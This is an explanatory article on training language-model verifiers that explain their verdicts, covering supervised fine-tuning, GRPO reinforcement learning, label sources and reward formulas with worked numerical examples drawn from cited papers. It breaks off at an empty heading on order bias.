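# Training verifiers that explain their verdicts: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and reward design

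## What is a verifier that explains its verdicts, and how is one trained?

A verifier is a language model that judges a piece of work, usually the output of another language model, called the generator. Developers use verifiers to score models on benchmarks, pick the best of several candidate answers, and supply the reward when training a generator. Some verifiers output only a number. An explaining verifier outputs a verdict, which a program can check against a known label, and an explanation, which justifies the verdict in writing. Research papers also call such a model a judge, a critic or a generative reward model, and call the explanation a rationale, a critique or an analysis.

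*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a school word problem. A man replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix, at $10, and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off when bundled. The problem asks how much he saves. The generator missed the word "each", so its solution priced the bundle at $8 and the saving at $42. The correct figures are $16 and $34. An older type of verifier, which outputs only a number, scored this solution 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The explaining verifier checked the solution step by step, marked the third step as incorrect, calculated the price of $16 and ended with "No". Its score, averaged over repeated samples, was 0.0015.

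The same verifier was much less decisive about an algebra slip in a harder problem, where its averaged score was 0.438. Because a verifier samples its text, it can produce a different explanation and verdict each time it judges the same solution. Averaging smooths out this variation, while the reinforcement learning described below depends on it.

### Verdict formats

The simplest verdict is yes or no. Zhang and colleagues use the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes" as a score, which lets them rank solutions with a yes-or-no question.

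A second format is a choice between two answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces an influential prompt of this type from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. The judge compares two responses in a short explanation, then answers A, B or C, where C means a tie. This format suits tasks such as creative writing, where answers aren't simply right or wrong but people prefer some to others. A known weakness is position bias, which means the verdict can flip when the two answers swap places, so Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained their judge on every pair in both orders.

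The third format is a grade. *J1* includes a variant that scores a single answer from 0 to 10, and graders of mathematical proofs often use the 0–7 scale of olympiad competitions. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, argue that a right-or-wrong verdict discards too much information. When their 0–7 grader picked the best of 16 proofs, its choices averaged 4.14 points. A naive binary grader's choices averaged 2.48, and always choosing the proof that experts scored highest would have given 4.62. The scale may not explain all of the difference between the two graders, because the better one also had a marking scheme and combined several runs.

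Developers can convert one format into another. The grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes the 0–7 scale but requires only a judgment of whether a proof would earn at least 6 and a one-paragraph summary of why. A prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026), a project on training a small model to prove theorems, requires the points themselves, a detailed assessment and a list of specific errors. The task is the same, but the list of errors is easier to check than a summary paragraph because a reader can go through it item by item.

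### Private reasoning and the explanation

Many recent verifiers write both a long reasoning trace and an explanation in the final response. In the trace, which the user often never sees, the model tries out steps and revises them. The prompt that Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave their proof verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* separates the two by having the model reason about the proof first and then present an evaluation and a score. Other verifiers merge them. The step-by-step check in *Generative Verifiers* is both reasoning and explanation, and *J1* outputs its reasoning followed directly by the verdict.

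Developers want explanations for three purposes. The first is to make verdicts more accurate, because a model that writes out its check can use the intermediate results. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared verifiers that reason before choosing between two stories with verifiers that answer immediately. The verifiers that reason matched the labels more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the two types were also trained differently, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. The second purpose is to guide revision. A generator or a person can repair a proof from a list of its flaws, but a bare "No" doesn't identify what to fix. The third is to help people check the verdict, since they can confirm or reject a stated flaw faster than they can search a whole proof for one.

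A text can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Rambling notes may lead to the right verdict but be useless to a reader. A tidy list of flaws may help with revision but not be what researchers call faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the verdict.

### Where the labels come from

To train a verifier, developers need work with known verdicts. The easiest source is an answer key. A program compares the final answer of a mathematical solution with the key and labels the solution right or wrong. However, Shao and colleagues point out that a solution can reach the correct answer through faulty logic, and that many proof problems have no final answer to compare.

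Experts can label outputs that can't be checked against an answer key. Ma and colleagues had five people with olympiad-level or Putnam-level experience grade 435 proofs written by models. On the 41% of proofs that more than one expert graded, the experts agreed to within one point 87.5% of the time. Even careful expert labels therefore contain some noise, and they are slow and expensive to produce.

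For matters of taste, labels come from preference data. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used pairs on which several human annotators had agreed. Raychev and colleagues started from Reddit votes, treating the higher-voted of two stories for the same prompt as the better one. In *J1*, a model writes a distorted version of a user's instruction and answers it, and that answer is labelled the worse one in the pair. This requires no human labour, but it assumes that the answer to the distorted instruction really is worse.

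A stronger model can also supply the labels. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter verifier on the Reddit votes, then used it to relabel about 21,800 pairs to train smaller verifiers. The large model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. A smaller verifier's score against such labels measures its agreement with the large model, so its agreement with human readers has to be measured separately.

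All of these labels concern the verdict, and none identifies a good explanation. Most of the difficulties in training verifiers that explain their verdicts follow from this lack of labels for explanations.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs. For a verifier, each example consists of a problem, a piece of work and a model judgment of it. Training adjusts the verifier so that it assigns a higher probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) of the example judgment, given all the text before it. In symbols, it minimises

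−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the input and yₜ is the t-th token of the example. Zhang and colleagues used examples that contain a step-by-step check, then the question whether the answer is correct, then "Yes" or "No".

SFT therefore needs example explanations as well as labels. People can write the explanations, or a stronger model can generate them, which is a form of distillation. Developers can also use rejection sampling, where they sample many judgments and keep only those that pass a check, such as having a correct verdict. The formula gives every token equal weight, even though the verdict may be a single token after several hundred tokens of explanation. A sound explanation worded differently from the example also raises the loss, just as an error does.

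### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

In reinforcement learning (RL), the verifier writes its own judgments instead of learning from example outputs. A reward function scores these judgments, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Sun and colleagues give the usual reward for a choice between two answers, which is 1 if the chosen answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. This is a verdict-only reward because the explanation doesn't affect it. An explanation reward also scores the quality of the explanation.

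Most of the work on explaining verifiers uses an RL method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each input, the verifier samples a group of judgments, and the reward function scores each one. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the judgment's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

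Suppose a verifier judges the cable-bill solution four times and correctly answers "No" twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the two correct judgments more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model, and it often adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

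| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row every reward equals the mean, so every difference is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The verifier learns nothing from such a group, or from a group of four wrong verdicts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves a more general result for rewards of 1 and 0. The update from a group equals the standard deviation of its rewards multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favours the correct outputs and the average direction that favours the incorrect ones. An evenly split group therefore gets the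 most weight, and a unanimous group gets none.

Unanimous groups are common. If a verifier judges a case correctly with probability p, a group of G judgments is unanimous with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. At p = 0.9, this is about 66% for groups of four and 43% for groups of eight, so cases the verifier usually judges correctly contribute little further training. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source RL system, discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones.

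The third row of the table shows that doubling every correct reward changes nothing. Raychev and colleagues ran into this when they added a bonus of 1 to correct verdicts whenever the majority of the verifier's verdicts was right in both orders of the two answers. Within a group, the bonus went to all the correct judgments or to none, so the division cancelled it, and they conclude that it supplied no separate training signal. An explanation reward can have an effect if it varies among the correct judgments of one group, because the division doesn't cancel those differences.

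As Lambert notes, GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage. If the reward depends only on the verdict, and a group contains both correct and incorrect verdicts, training makes the explanations that precede correct verdicts more likely too, whether or not they are sound. A judgment that answers "No" to the cable-bill solution because of an imaginary error in the Netflix price earns the same reward as one that catches the missing "each". A correct verdict whose explanation misses or misstates the real reason is an instance of spurious correctness.

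Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a simpler alternative that trains on fixed pairs of outputs, one better and one worse, instead of rewards computed during training. It raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model.

### From scalar reward models to RL-trained judges

Explaining verifiers developed from scalar reward models, which are language models with an added layer that outputs a single number. Developers train them on pairs of answers so that the preferred answer receives the higher number. Scalar reward models became a standard part of training chat assistants in the early 2020s. Researchers also trained classifiers to estimate whether a mathematical solution is correct; V, Rathee and Anand (2025) call these discriminative verifiers in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*.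 In 2023 researchers began prompting ordinary chat models to act as judges, with no special training. These judges produced explanations but often did worse than trained verifiers on reasoning tasks.

Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2024, using SFT to train a model to write a check and then a verdict. When their verifier chose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Other groups trained judges with DPO in the same period. In 2025 researchers turned to RL with verdict-based rewards, but the survey by V and colleagues lists some RL-trained generative verifiers from 2024. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes the turn to RL to the progress of reasoning models.

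*J1* offers a fairly direct comparison of DPO and RL because Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judge on the same 22,000 pairs as EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained with DPO. On a benchmark of human preferences and checkable answers, the 70-billion-parameter *J1* scored 69.6% against EvalPlanner's 67.9%. At 8 billion parameters the gap was wider, 59.8% against 54.1%. An 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model trained on about a million pairs scored 60.9%, slightly above *J1* at that size. Lambert's textbook (September 2026 edition) still places generative reward models behind existing reward models on such benchmarks. Accuracy is therefore a weaker reason to choose a verifier that explains its verdicts over a good scalar model than over a prompted judge, but a scalar model gives no reasons that a generator could use to revise its answer or a person could check.

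## What does supervised fine-tuning add before reinforcement learning?

Developers usually train an explaining verifier with SFT first, then RL. RL can only reinforce judgments that the verifier already produces, so the starting model has to write a correct judgment in the required form at least sometimes. Suppose a model follows the format in 5% of its attempts and gives the right verdict in 60% of those. Only 3% of its judgments then receive a reward. A group of eight judgments contains no rewarded judgment about 78% of the time, and such a group gives GRPO no training signal.

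In *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search*, Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026) describe a failure of this kind at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. Their verifier grades a post's relevance to a search query from −1 to 3. It has to compare the two in general terms, apply the platform's rules for special cases and then reach a final judgment, giving a score after each step. When they applied RL without SFT first in preliminary experiments, the model often failed to follow these steps. The model had 32 billion parameters, so small size was not the cause. They therefore added an SFT stage before RL, often called a warm-up or a cold start.

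### How developers build the examples

Developers first ask a strong model, called the teacher, to judge work whose correct verdict they already know. At Xiaohongshu the teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which received the same three-step prompt that the verifier would later follow. Developers then use rejection sampling, discarding judgments whose verdicts don't match the labels. This left Zeng and colleagues with 500,000 judgments. Filtering changes the mix of grades whenever the teacher gets some grades right more often than others, as happened here, so they resampled the set to restore the original proportions of the five grades.

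Many developers then filter for length and format. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to decide whether a scientific answer is equivalent to a reference answer, for example when both give the same formula in different forms. They wanted short judgments because a verifier may run many thousands of times. When the teacher was a reasoning model, which thinks at length before it responds, they kept only its final summary. When it was an ordinary chat model, they removed judgments that were too long or poorly structured.

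The last step is fine-tuning, using the token-by-token loss described in the previous section. Zheng and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the teachers' complete reasoning, but this made the verifier's outputs much longer without making its verdicts more accurate. After fine-tuning, they ran RL with a penalty for overlong outputs. On their benchmark, the finished 8-billion-parameter verifier used 491 tokens per judgment and was 86.3% accurate, while the standard Qwen3 model of the same size used 1,033 tokens and was 74.5% accurate. Rewording the prompt lowered the verifier's score by less than one point on each of two benchmarks, while the much larger Qwen3-235B lost almost six points on one of them.

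### Bad explanations that pass the filter

Filtering on the verdict doesn't check the explanation, so it lets through spurious correctness, where the verdict is right but the explanation is wrong. If a teacher correctly rejects the cable-bill solution but cites an imaginary error in the Netflix price, SFT trains the verifier to reproduce that explanation word for word.

When explanations are filtered by whether their verdict is right, the number of bad ones that pass depends on how easily faulty reasoning can reach the right verdict. A finer grading scale makes this less likely, so fewer bad explanations pass. Suppose 20% of a teacher's explanations are unsound and lead to a random verdict, while the sound ones always lead to the right one. With a yes-or-no verdict, half of the unsound explanations pass, and they make up about 11% of the filtered set. With five equally likely grades, a fifth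 of them pass, and they make up about 5%.

Sampling several judgments per case can fill the training set with explanations that reached the right verdict by luck. If a model can only guess on a yes-or-no case, at least one of four attempts will still be right 94% of the time, and the case enters the training set with that attempt's explanation. Such cases are often the hardest ones, where a sound explanation would be most valuable.

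Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, defend relying on the verdict. Their verifier, UnifiedReward-Think, compares two images, two videos or two answers to a question about an image or video. It scores each candidate on several qualities and combines the scores to pick the winner, so they argue that a correct choice validates the reasoning that led to it. They make this argument about RL, but it would apply equally to the filter. The verdict does depend on the scores, but nothing ensures that the scores fit the images. Two wrong scores can cancel out, and a model that favours one image from the start can give it whatever scores make it win.

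### Distillation plus RL compared with RL alone

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) test supervised fine-tuning most directly, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained verifiers to grade responses to general user requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They chose gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, as the teacher, partly because its reasoning is visible. The teacher also supplied the labels, so a verdict counted as correct if it matched the teacher's grade.

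The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues trained one version of each with SFT on about 164,000 of the teacher's judgments, including the reasoning, and then with GRPO, using a reward based on the squared error of the grade. They trained the other version with GRPO only. They measured both versions' agreement with the teacher's grades on 738 held-out responses using Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied here by 100, so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

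| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, then RL | 85.94 | 89.34 |
| RL only | 85.10 | 85.99 |

Distillation added 0.8 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one. SFT on the teacher's grades alone had a much larger effect. It raised agreement from 41.73 to 87.82 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answered with a grade and no reasoning.

The setup also favours distillation. Since gpt-oss-120b wrote the example judgments, set the labels and graded the test, a verifier that imitates its reasoning should predict its grades well, including its mistakes. The experiment can't show whether distilled verifiers agree better with people. However, the RL-only verifiers were also worse reward sources, because generators trained against them scored highly with those verifiers but not with gpt-oss-120b.

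In the two-stage version, Liu and colleagues found that RL helped mainly by making the outputs well formed. After SFT, 5–10% of the judgments were malformed, for instance because the model repeated itself or never stopped writing. RL cut this to less than 1%. The improvement matters in practice because malformed judgments don't provide a usable grade, but the model already had most of its grading skill before RL.

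Training on longer teacher reasoning also increased a verifier's agreement with the teacher. Liu and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at three levels of effort and trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier on the results of each. The verifiers' reasoning averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and their agreement with the teacher was 79.88, 85.99 and 89.34, respectively. This seems to conflict with SCI-Verifier, where longer examples didn't help. The difference in task is a likely reason, since checking whether two formulas are equal often takes a few lines, while grading an open-ended response means weighing several qualities against each other. The labels also came from the teacher at its highest effort, which may have favoured the verifier trained on that reasoning.

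### What each stage does for accuracy

In UnifiedReward-Think, Wang and colleagues split SFT into two parts and measured accuracy after each. They started from an existing verifier that gave direct answers or only brief reasons. They first fine-tuned it on GPT-4o judgments drawn from a set of 5,000 and covering only image generation. Then they had the verifier judge a much larger and more varied set of cases, fine-tuned it on the judgments with correct verdicts, and used the cases it got wrong for GRPO.

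| After this stage | Image understanding | Image generation | Video generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.5 | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's judgments | 66.9 | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| SFT on its own correct judgments | 72.1 | 72.0 | 78.9 |
| GRPO | 73.8 | 72.5 | 82.3 |

Training on the teacher's judgments made the verifier slightly less accurate on all three benchmarks. It learned to write a long, structured comparison but wasn't yet good at reaching verdicts that way. Fine-tuning on its own correct judgments, known as rejection sampling, more than made up the loss. This step improved accuracy more than GRPO did on each benchmark, by a wide margin on images and a narrow one on video, although Wang and colleagues credit GRPO with the largest gains. GRPO came last and worked on the hardest cases, so it had less room to improve the score. It still raised accuracy on questions about hallucinated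 image content from 64.9% to 72.7%.

The drop in accuracy was far larger at Xiaohongshu. A model that Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned on 200,000 grades without reasoning chose the right one of five grades 78.6% of the time on randomly sampled queries. The same model reached 59.4% when fine-tuned instead on 150,000 of DeepSeek-R1's judgments, and 63.1% with 500,000. After SFT on 150,000 judgments and GRPO on another 50,000 cases, accuracy was 80.9%. A variant of GRPO that also used the score after each step reached 81.2%. On rare queries, the model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 77.0%, slightly below the 77.7% of the model trained on grades alone.

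In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, RL added little beyond better formatting, while at Xiaohongshu it raised accuracy by more than 20 points after SFT. The source of the labels probably explains much of this difference. Liu and colleagues used the teacher's own grades as labels, so the teacher's reasoning always led to them. At Xiaohongshu, trained annotators assigned the grades using the platform's detailed guidelines. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had to work from the rules in its prompt, and its reasoning may have fitted the annotators' decisions poorly even when its final grade matched theirs. If so, the student can learn the three-step form from the teacher, but it has to learn the grading standard from the labels during RL.

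SCI-Verifier falls between these two cases. Zheng and colleagues report that SFT alone gave fairly strong results and that adding RL improved them, especially on benchmarks unlike the training data. RL did poorly when applied directly to a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, but was competitive when applied to a model that could already reason. The benefit of SFT therefore depends a good deal on what the starting model can already do.

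### Verifiers trained without a teacher

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the verifier can replace the teacher. Its verifier, TIR-Judge, writes and runs short Python programs while it judges. In one example, the user asks for a letter written in capitals with at least 40 Os. An ordinary model miscounts the Os in both candidate responses and picks the wrong one, while TIR-Judge counts them with a program.

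Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the distilled version of TIR-Judge on about 10,000 judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with correct verdicts, before RL. The other version, TIR-Judge-Zero, had no teacher but still used SFT. It started with RL, and they then sampled four judgments per case from the resulting model and kept those with the correct verdict, the right format and code that ran without errors. If several passed, they kept only one, preferring the shortest or the one with the fewest program runs. They fine-tuned the original model on this set, ran RL again, and repeated the cycle.

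The two versions did about equally well. When choosing between two responses, Zero averaged 76.4% accuracy over six benchmarks at 4 billion parameters, and the distilled version averaged 75.2%. At 8 billion, they averaged 76.5% and 76.7%. The distilled version was better at judging whether responses followed instructions, and Zero was better on a benchmark of mostly mathematical, scientific and coding questions. Zero went through repeated rounds of RL, so it may have needed more computation to reach the same level.

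RL did more here than fix formatting, since less than 1% of the starting model's outputs had code formatting errors. The share with syntax errors fell from 4.95% to 1.20% in Zero, and fine-tuning on filtered judgments without RL improved accuracy only modestly. The starting models had already received general instruction training, which helps explain why they could begin with RL when SCI-Verifier's base models could not.

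*J1*, the judge by Whitehouse and colleagues, was also trained without a teacher. Xu and colleagues list it among the judges that used no distilled judgments, which rules out the usual first stage of fine-tuning on a teacher's judgments. *J1* could still have been fine-tuned on its own outputs before reinforcement learning.

### Skipping RL instead

In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a family of verifiers called FARE using SFT without RL. They collected 2.5 million cases from mathematics, code, chat, safety and the use of software tools, and worked through them in batches. For each case, the verifier wrote four judgments. They kept one correct judgment at random, or dropped the case if there was none, then fine-tuned the verifier on the judgments they had kept before starting the next batch. Because most of the training text came from the verifier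 itself, the verifier didn't have to imitate a style of reasoning unlike its own, which is a common problem with distillation.

Large-scale SFT can produce verifiers that compete with RL-trained ones. On JudgeBench, a set of hard reasoning questions, the 8-billion-parameter FARE, trained with SFT, picked the better answer in both presentation orders 55.7% of the time, against 42.0% for the RL-trained *J1* of the same size. The 20-billion-parameter FARE scored 64.3%, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter *J1* at 60.0%.

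It's harder to conclude that RL is unnecessary, because FARE had over a hundred times as many training cases as *J1*, and newer starting models. The larger FARE began as gpt-oss-20B, which already scored 59.4% on JudgeBench, almost as high as the 70-billion-parameter *J1*. Training added about five points. An RL run on the same 2.5 million cases would settle the question, but it would be very expensive, and cost was one of the reasons for choosing SFT. The smaller FARE also relied partly on a teacher, as it began with a round of SFT on judgments by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

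FARE also shows that filtering explanations by their verdicts guarantees little about the explanations themselves. The smaller model's explanations had all passed this filter during training, yet its average accuracy on five benchmarks of paired answers rose from 66.0% to 69.2% when it answered without explaining. The training data included some examples with the explanation removed, so that part of the training signal concerned only the verdict, and these examples also made it possible for the verifier to answer directly. Without written reasoning, however, the larger model's score on finding the faulty step in a mathematical solution fell from 84.4 to 73.3.

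### When the first stage is worth including

SFT is most clearly useful when a model rarely produces an acceptable judgment by itself. Base models are the main example, and small models are more likely to have the problem than large ones. Liu and colleagues noticed that the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 often skipped its reasoning even with reasoning switched on. But smaller models don't always benefit more from SFT. Distillation helped their 4-billion-parameter verifier less than their 8-billion-parameter one, and the 4-billion-parameter TIR-Judge did slightly better without distillation.

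A strict or unusual output format is another good reason to use supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, as the 32-billion-parameter model at Xiaohongshu shows. A few thousand examples may be enough to teach a format. UnifiedReward-Think learned its format from image comparisons alone and then used it for videos.

SFT can also transfer a teacher's way of judging if developers can see its reasoning and trust its standard. Many commercial models hide their full reasoning or show only a summary. A summary may be enough for a simple check such as SCI-Verifier's, but the results at different levels of effort suggest that it would leave out useful reasoning in more complicated grading. If the labels follow a standard that the teacher doesn't share, it is safer to use a short SFT warm-up to teach the format, then RL on the labels.

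Developers can skip the teacher when the starting model already follows instructions, reasons before answering and gets a fair share of verdicts right. To check this before training, they can sample eight judgments for each of a few hundred cases and count the groups that contain both correct and incorrect verdicts. If there are many such groups, RL has a training signal from the start.

### Judging newer generators

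Whichever recipe developers choose, the verifier is trained on the outputs of particular generators, and new ones soon replace them. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well verifiers perform after this change. They divided generators into a mostly older, weaker group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a mostly newer, stronger group, which solved 42–50%. Each test paired a correct and an incorrect solution from the same generator, and the verifier had to pick the correct one in both orders of presentation.

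Training three models with SFT, DPO and a combination of the two produced nine verifiers. After training on solutions by the weaker generators, all nine did worse on solutions by the stronger generators, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of this drop may occur because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Retraining the verifiers on the stronger generators' solutions gives a better idea of how much the outdated examples matter. On those generators' solutions, the retrained verifiers beat the outdated ones by 4.0 to 7.6 points when training used DPO, alone or with SFT, but by only 0.3 to 2.0 points when it used SFT alone.

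The retrained verifiers remained usable on the weaker generators' solutions, scoring between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above verifiers trained on those solutions. Developers may also be able to update an existing verifier instead of training a new one each time. When Singh and colleagues continued training the old DPO verifiers on new solutions, two of the three came within a point of a verifier trained on the new solutions from scratch.

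Verifiers' accuracy fell more on new problems than on solutions from new generators. Verifiers were up to 10.2 points less accurate on problems not seen in training than on new solutions to familiar problems. A developer who tests a verifier only on new solutions to familiar problems will therefore tend to overestimate its accuracy.

None of these verifiers went through RL, so it is still unclear whether RL-trained verifiers become outdated more slowly. RL-trained verifiers write their own judgments during training instead of imitating a teacher's, but the solutions they judge still come from a fixed set of generators. FARE's developers tried to broaden that set by using 12 generators from six model families. The newest generator in the test by Singh and colleagues dates from March 2025, and verifiers now have to judge much stronger models.

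## How should a verdict be rewarded?

A program can reward a verdict just by comparing it with the label. The choice of reward formula matters most when the verifier is unsure, because it determines whether giving the most likely grade or a grade between the plausible ones brings a higher reward on average.

### Exact match and distance

The simplest reward is exact match, which is 1 if the verdict equals the label and 0 otherwise. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes RL with this reward as the dominant way to train judges that choose between two answers.

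Developers can also limit which tokens the reward acts on. *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies an exact-match signal only to the token that states the verdict. Training raises the probability of the right verdict until it exceeds that of the wrong one by a set margin. The paper uses SFT on judgments with correct verdicts to train the rest of the text. This prevents the reward from directly reinforcing a bad explanation, but also from improving the explanations.

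Exact match suits yes-or-no verdicts and choices between two answers. It is cruder for grades, because it treats a 6 and a 0 as equally wrong when the true grade is 7. Distance rewards give partial credit for near misses. In DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues use three grades: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a proof with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The reward is

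1 − |predicted grade − true grade|.

Liu and colleagues, whose verifiers grade from 0 to 9, square the distance and divide it by 81, the square of the largest possible error:

1 − (predicted grade − true grade)² / 81.

An error of one grade costs only 0.012, an error of three costs 0.11, and an error of nine costs the full point.

### What an unsure verifier learns to answer

Each formula favours a different answer when several grades are plausible. Exact match favours the most likely grade. Absolute distance favours the median, which is the grade with at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. Squared distance favours the mean, or the permitted grade closest to it.

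Suppose the verifier can't tell whether one step of a proof is correct. The proof is complete if the step holds and worthless if it fails. Based on the verifier's evidence, the proof has a 45% chance of grade 0, a 10% chance of grade 0.5 and a 45% chance of grade 1. The table shows the average reward for each answer.

| Answer | Exact match | Absolute distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
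| 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.525 |

For example, under absolute distance, the answer 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5 in the 90% of cases where the true grade is 0 or 1, and a reward of 1 in the other 10%, for an average of 0.55. Both distance rewards favour the middle grade even though it is the least likely to be right, weakly under absolute distance and strongly under squared distance.

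Whether this hedging does harm depends on how people use the grade. If they use it to rank proofs, a middle grade is reasonable, since a proof that is equally likely to be perfect or worthless should rank between a perfect proof and a worthless one. But on DeepSeekMath-V2's scale, a grade of 0.5 means that the proof is sound apart from minor errors. There is only a 10% chance of that, based on the verifier's evidence, so the grade would mislead a reader who takes it literally.

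### Relative gaps within a group

Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, the gaps between them matter more than their size. Suppose the true grade is 1 and a group contains one judgment at each grade. The advantages are then:

| Answer | Exact match | Absolute distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.71 | −1.22 | −1.37 |
| 0.5 | −0.71 | 0 | +0.39 |
| 1 | +1.41 | +1.22 | +0.98 |

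Exact match discourages the middle grade, absolute distance neither discourages nor reinforces it, and squared distance reinforces it even though it is wrong. The rescaling therefore does not remove the incentive to hedge. Averaged over many proofs like the one in the example, the middle grade's advantage is −0.49 under exact match, +0.14 under absolute distance and +0.49 under squared distance.

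Rescaling can also cancel the partial credit that a distance reward gives for near misses. Suppose the true grade on the 0–9 scale is 7, and a verifier answers 6, 6, 7 and 7. The rewards are 0.988, 0.988, 1 and 1, but rescaling turns them into advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as under exact match. Partial credit only has an effect when a group contains errors of different sizes.

### Format checks

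A program can only score a verdict it can find, so most rewards include a format check. Shao and colleagues multiply the grade's reward by 1 if the output contains two set phrases and a grade in a box, and by 0 otherwise, so a malformed judgment gets the same reward as the worst possible grade. Liu and colleagues instead give −1 for an invalid grade, which is lower than the reward for any valid one. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, then adds 0.5 for correct formatting or subtracts 0.5 for incorrect formatting. If the program can still read the verdict, a correct but badly formatted judgment gets 0.5, the same as a wrong but well-formatted one.

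A large penalty for malformed output can obscure the difference in reward between right and wrong grades. If one of the two 7s in the earlier group is malformed and earns −1, the advantages become +0.57 for each 6, +0.59 for the remaining 7 and −1.73 for the malformed output. Training then reinforces the right and wrong grades almost equally. Liu and colleagues saw a failure rate of 5–10% after SFT. If failures are independent, 34–57% of their groups of eight would contain at least one malformed judgment. This may partly explain why RL mainly improved formatting in their experiment.

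A format reward isn't always necessary. Whitehouse and colleagues added one to *J1* and saw slightly lower accuracy on five of six benchmarks. They also tried a negative reward for wrong verdicts, which made no consistent difference. This is expected under standard GRPO, where rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. The two versions still differed by 6.3 points on FollowBenchEval, which has only 205 pairs, so gaps of that size between reward schemes on a small benchmark may be noise.

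### Unbalanced labels

Under an exact-match reward, an unsure verifier also learns to favour the most common verdict in training. If 80% of the training proofs are flawed, a verifier that can't tell good proofs from bad earns 0.8 on average by rejecting everything and 0.5 by picking each verdict at random half the time.

The share of correct proofs in the training set also affects the verdicts of better verifiers. Suppose a proof has features that are 1.5 times as common in correct proofs as in flawed ones. If half of all proofs are correct, this one has a 60% chance of being correct, so the verifier should accept it. If only 20% are correct, the chance falls to 27%, and rejecting it has the higher expected reward. That decision is right for the training set but wrong for a stronger generator that gets half of its proofs right.

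GRPO makes a habit of favoring one verdict hard to undo. If a verifier rejects correct proofs 95% of the time, about 66% of its groups of eight judgments on those proofs are unanimous and provide no correction. Raising the reward for correct verdicts on the rarer label doesn't help, because all judgments in a group share a label and GRPO cancels the increase when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Balancing the training data avoids this problem. For example, when a verifier chooses between answers A and B, developers can make A the right answer in half of the cases.

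### Order bias

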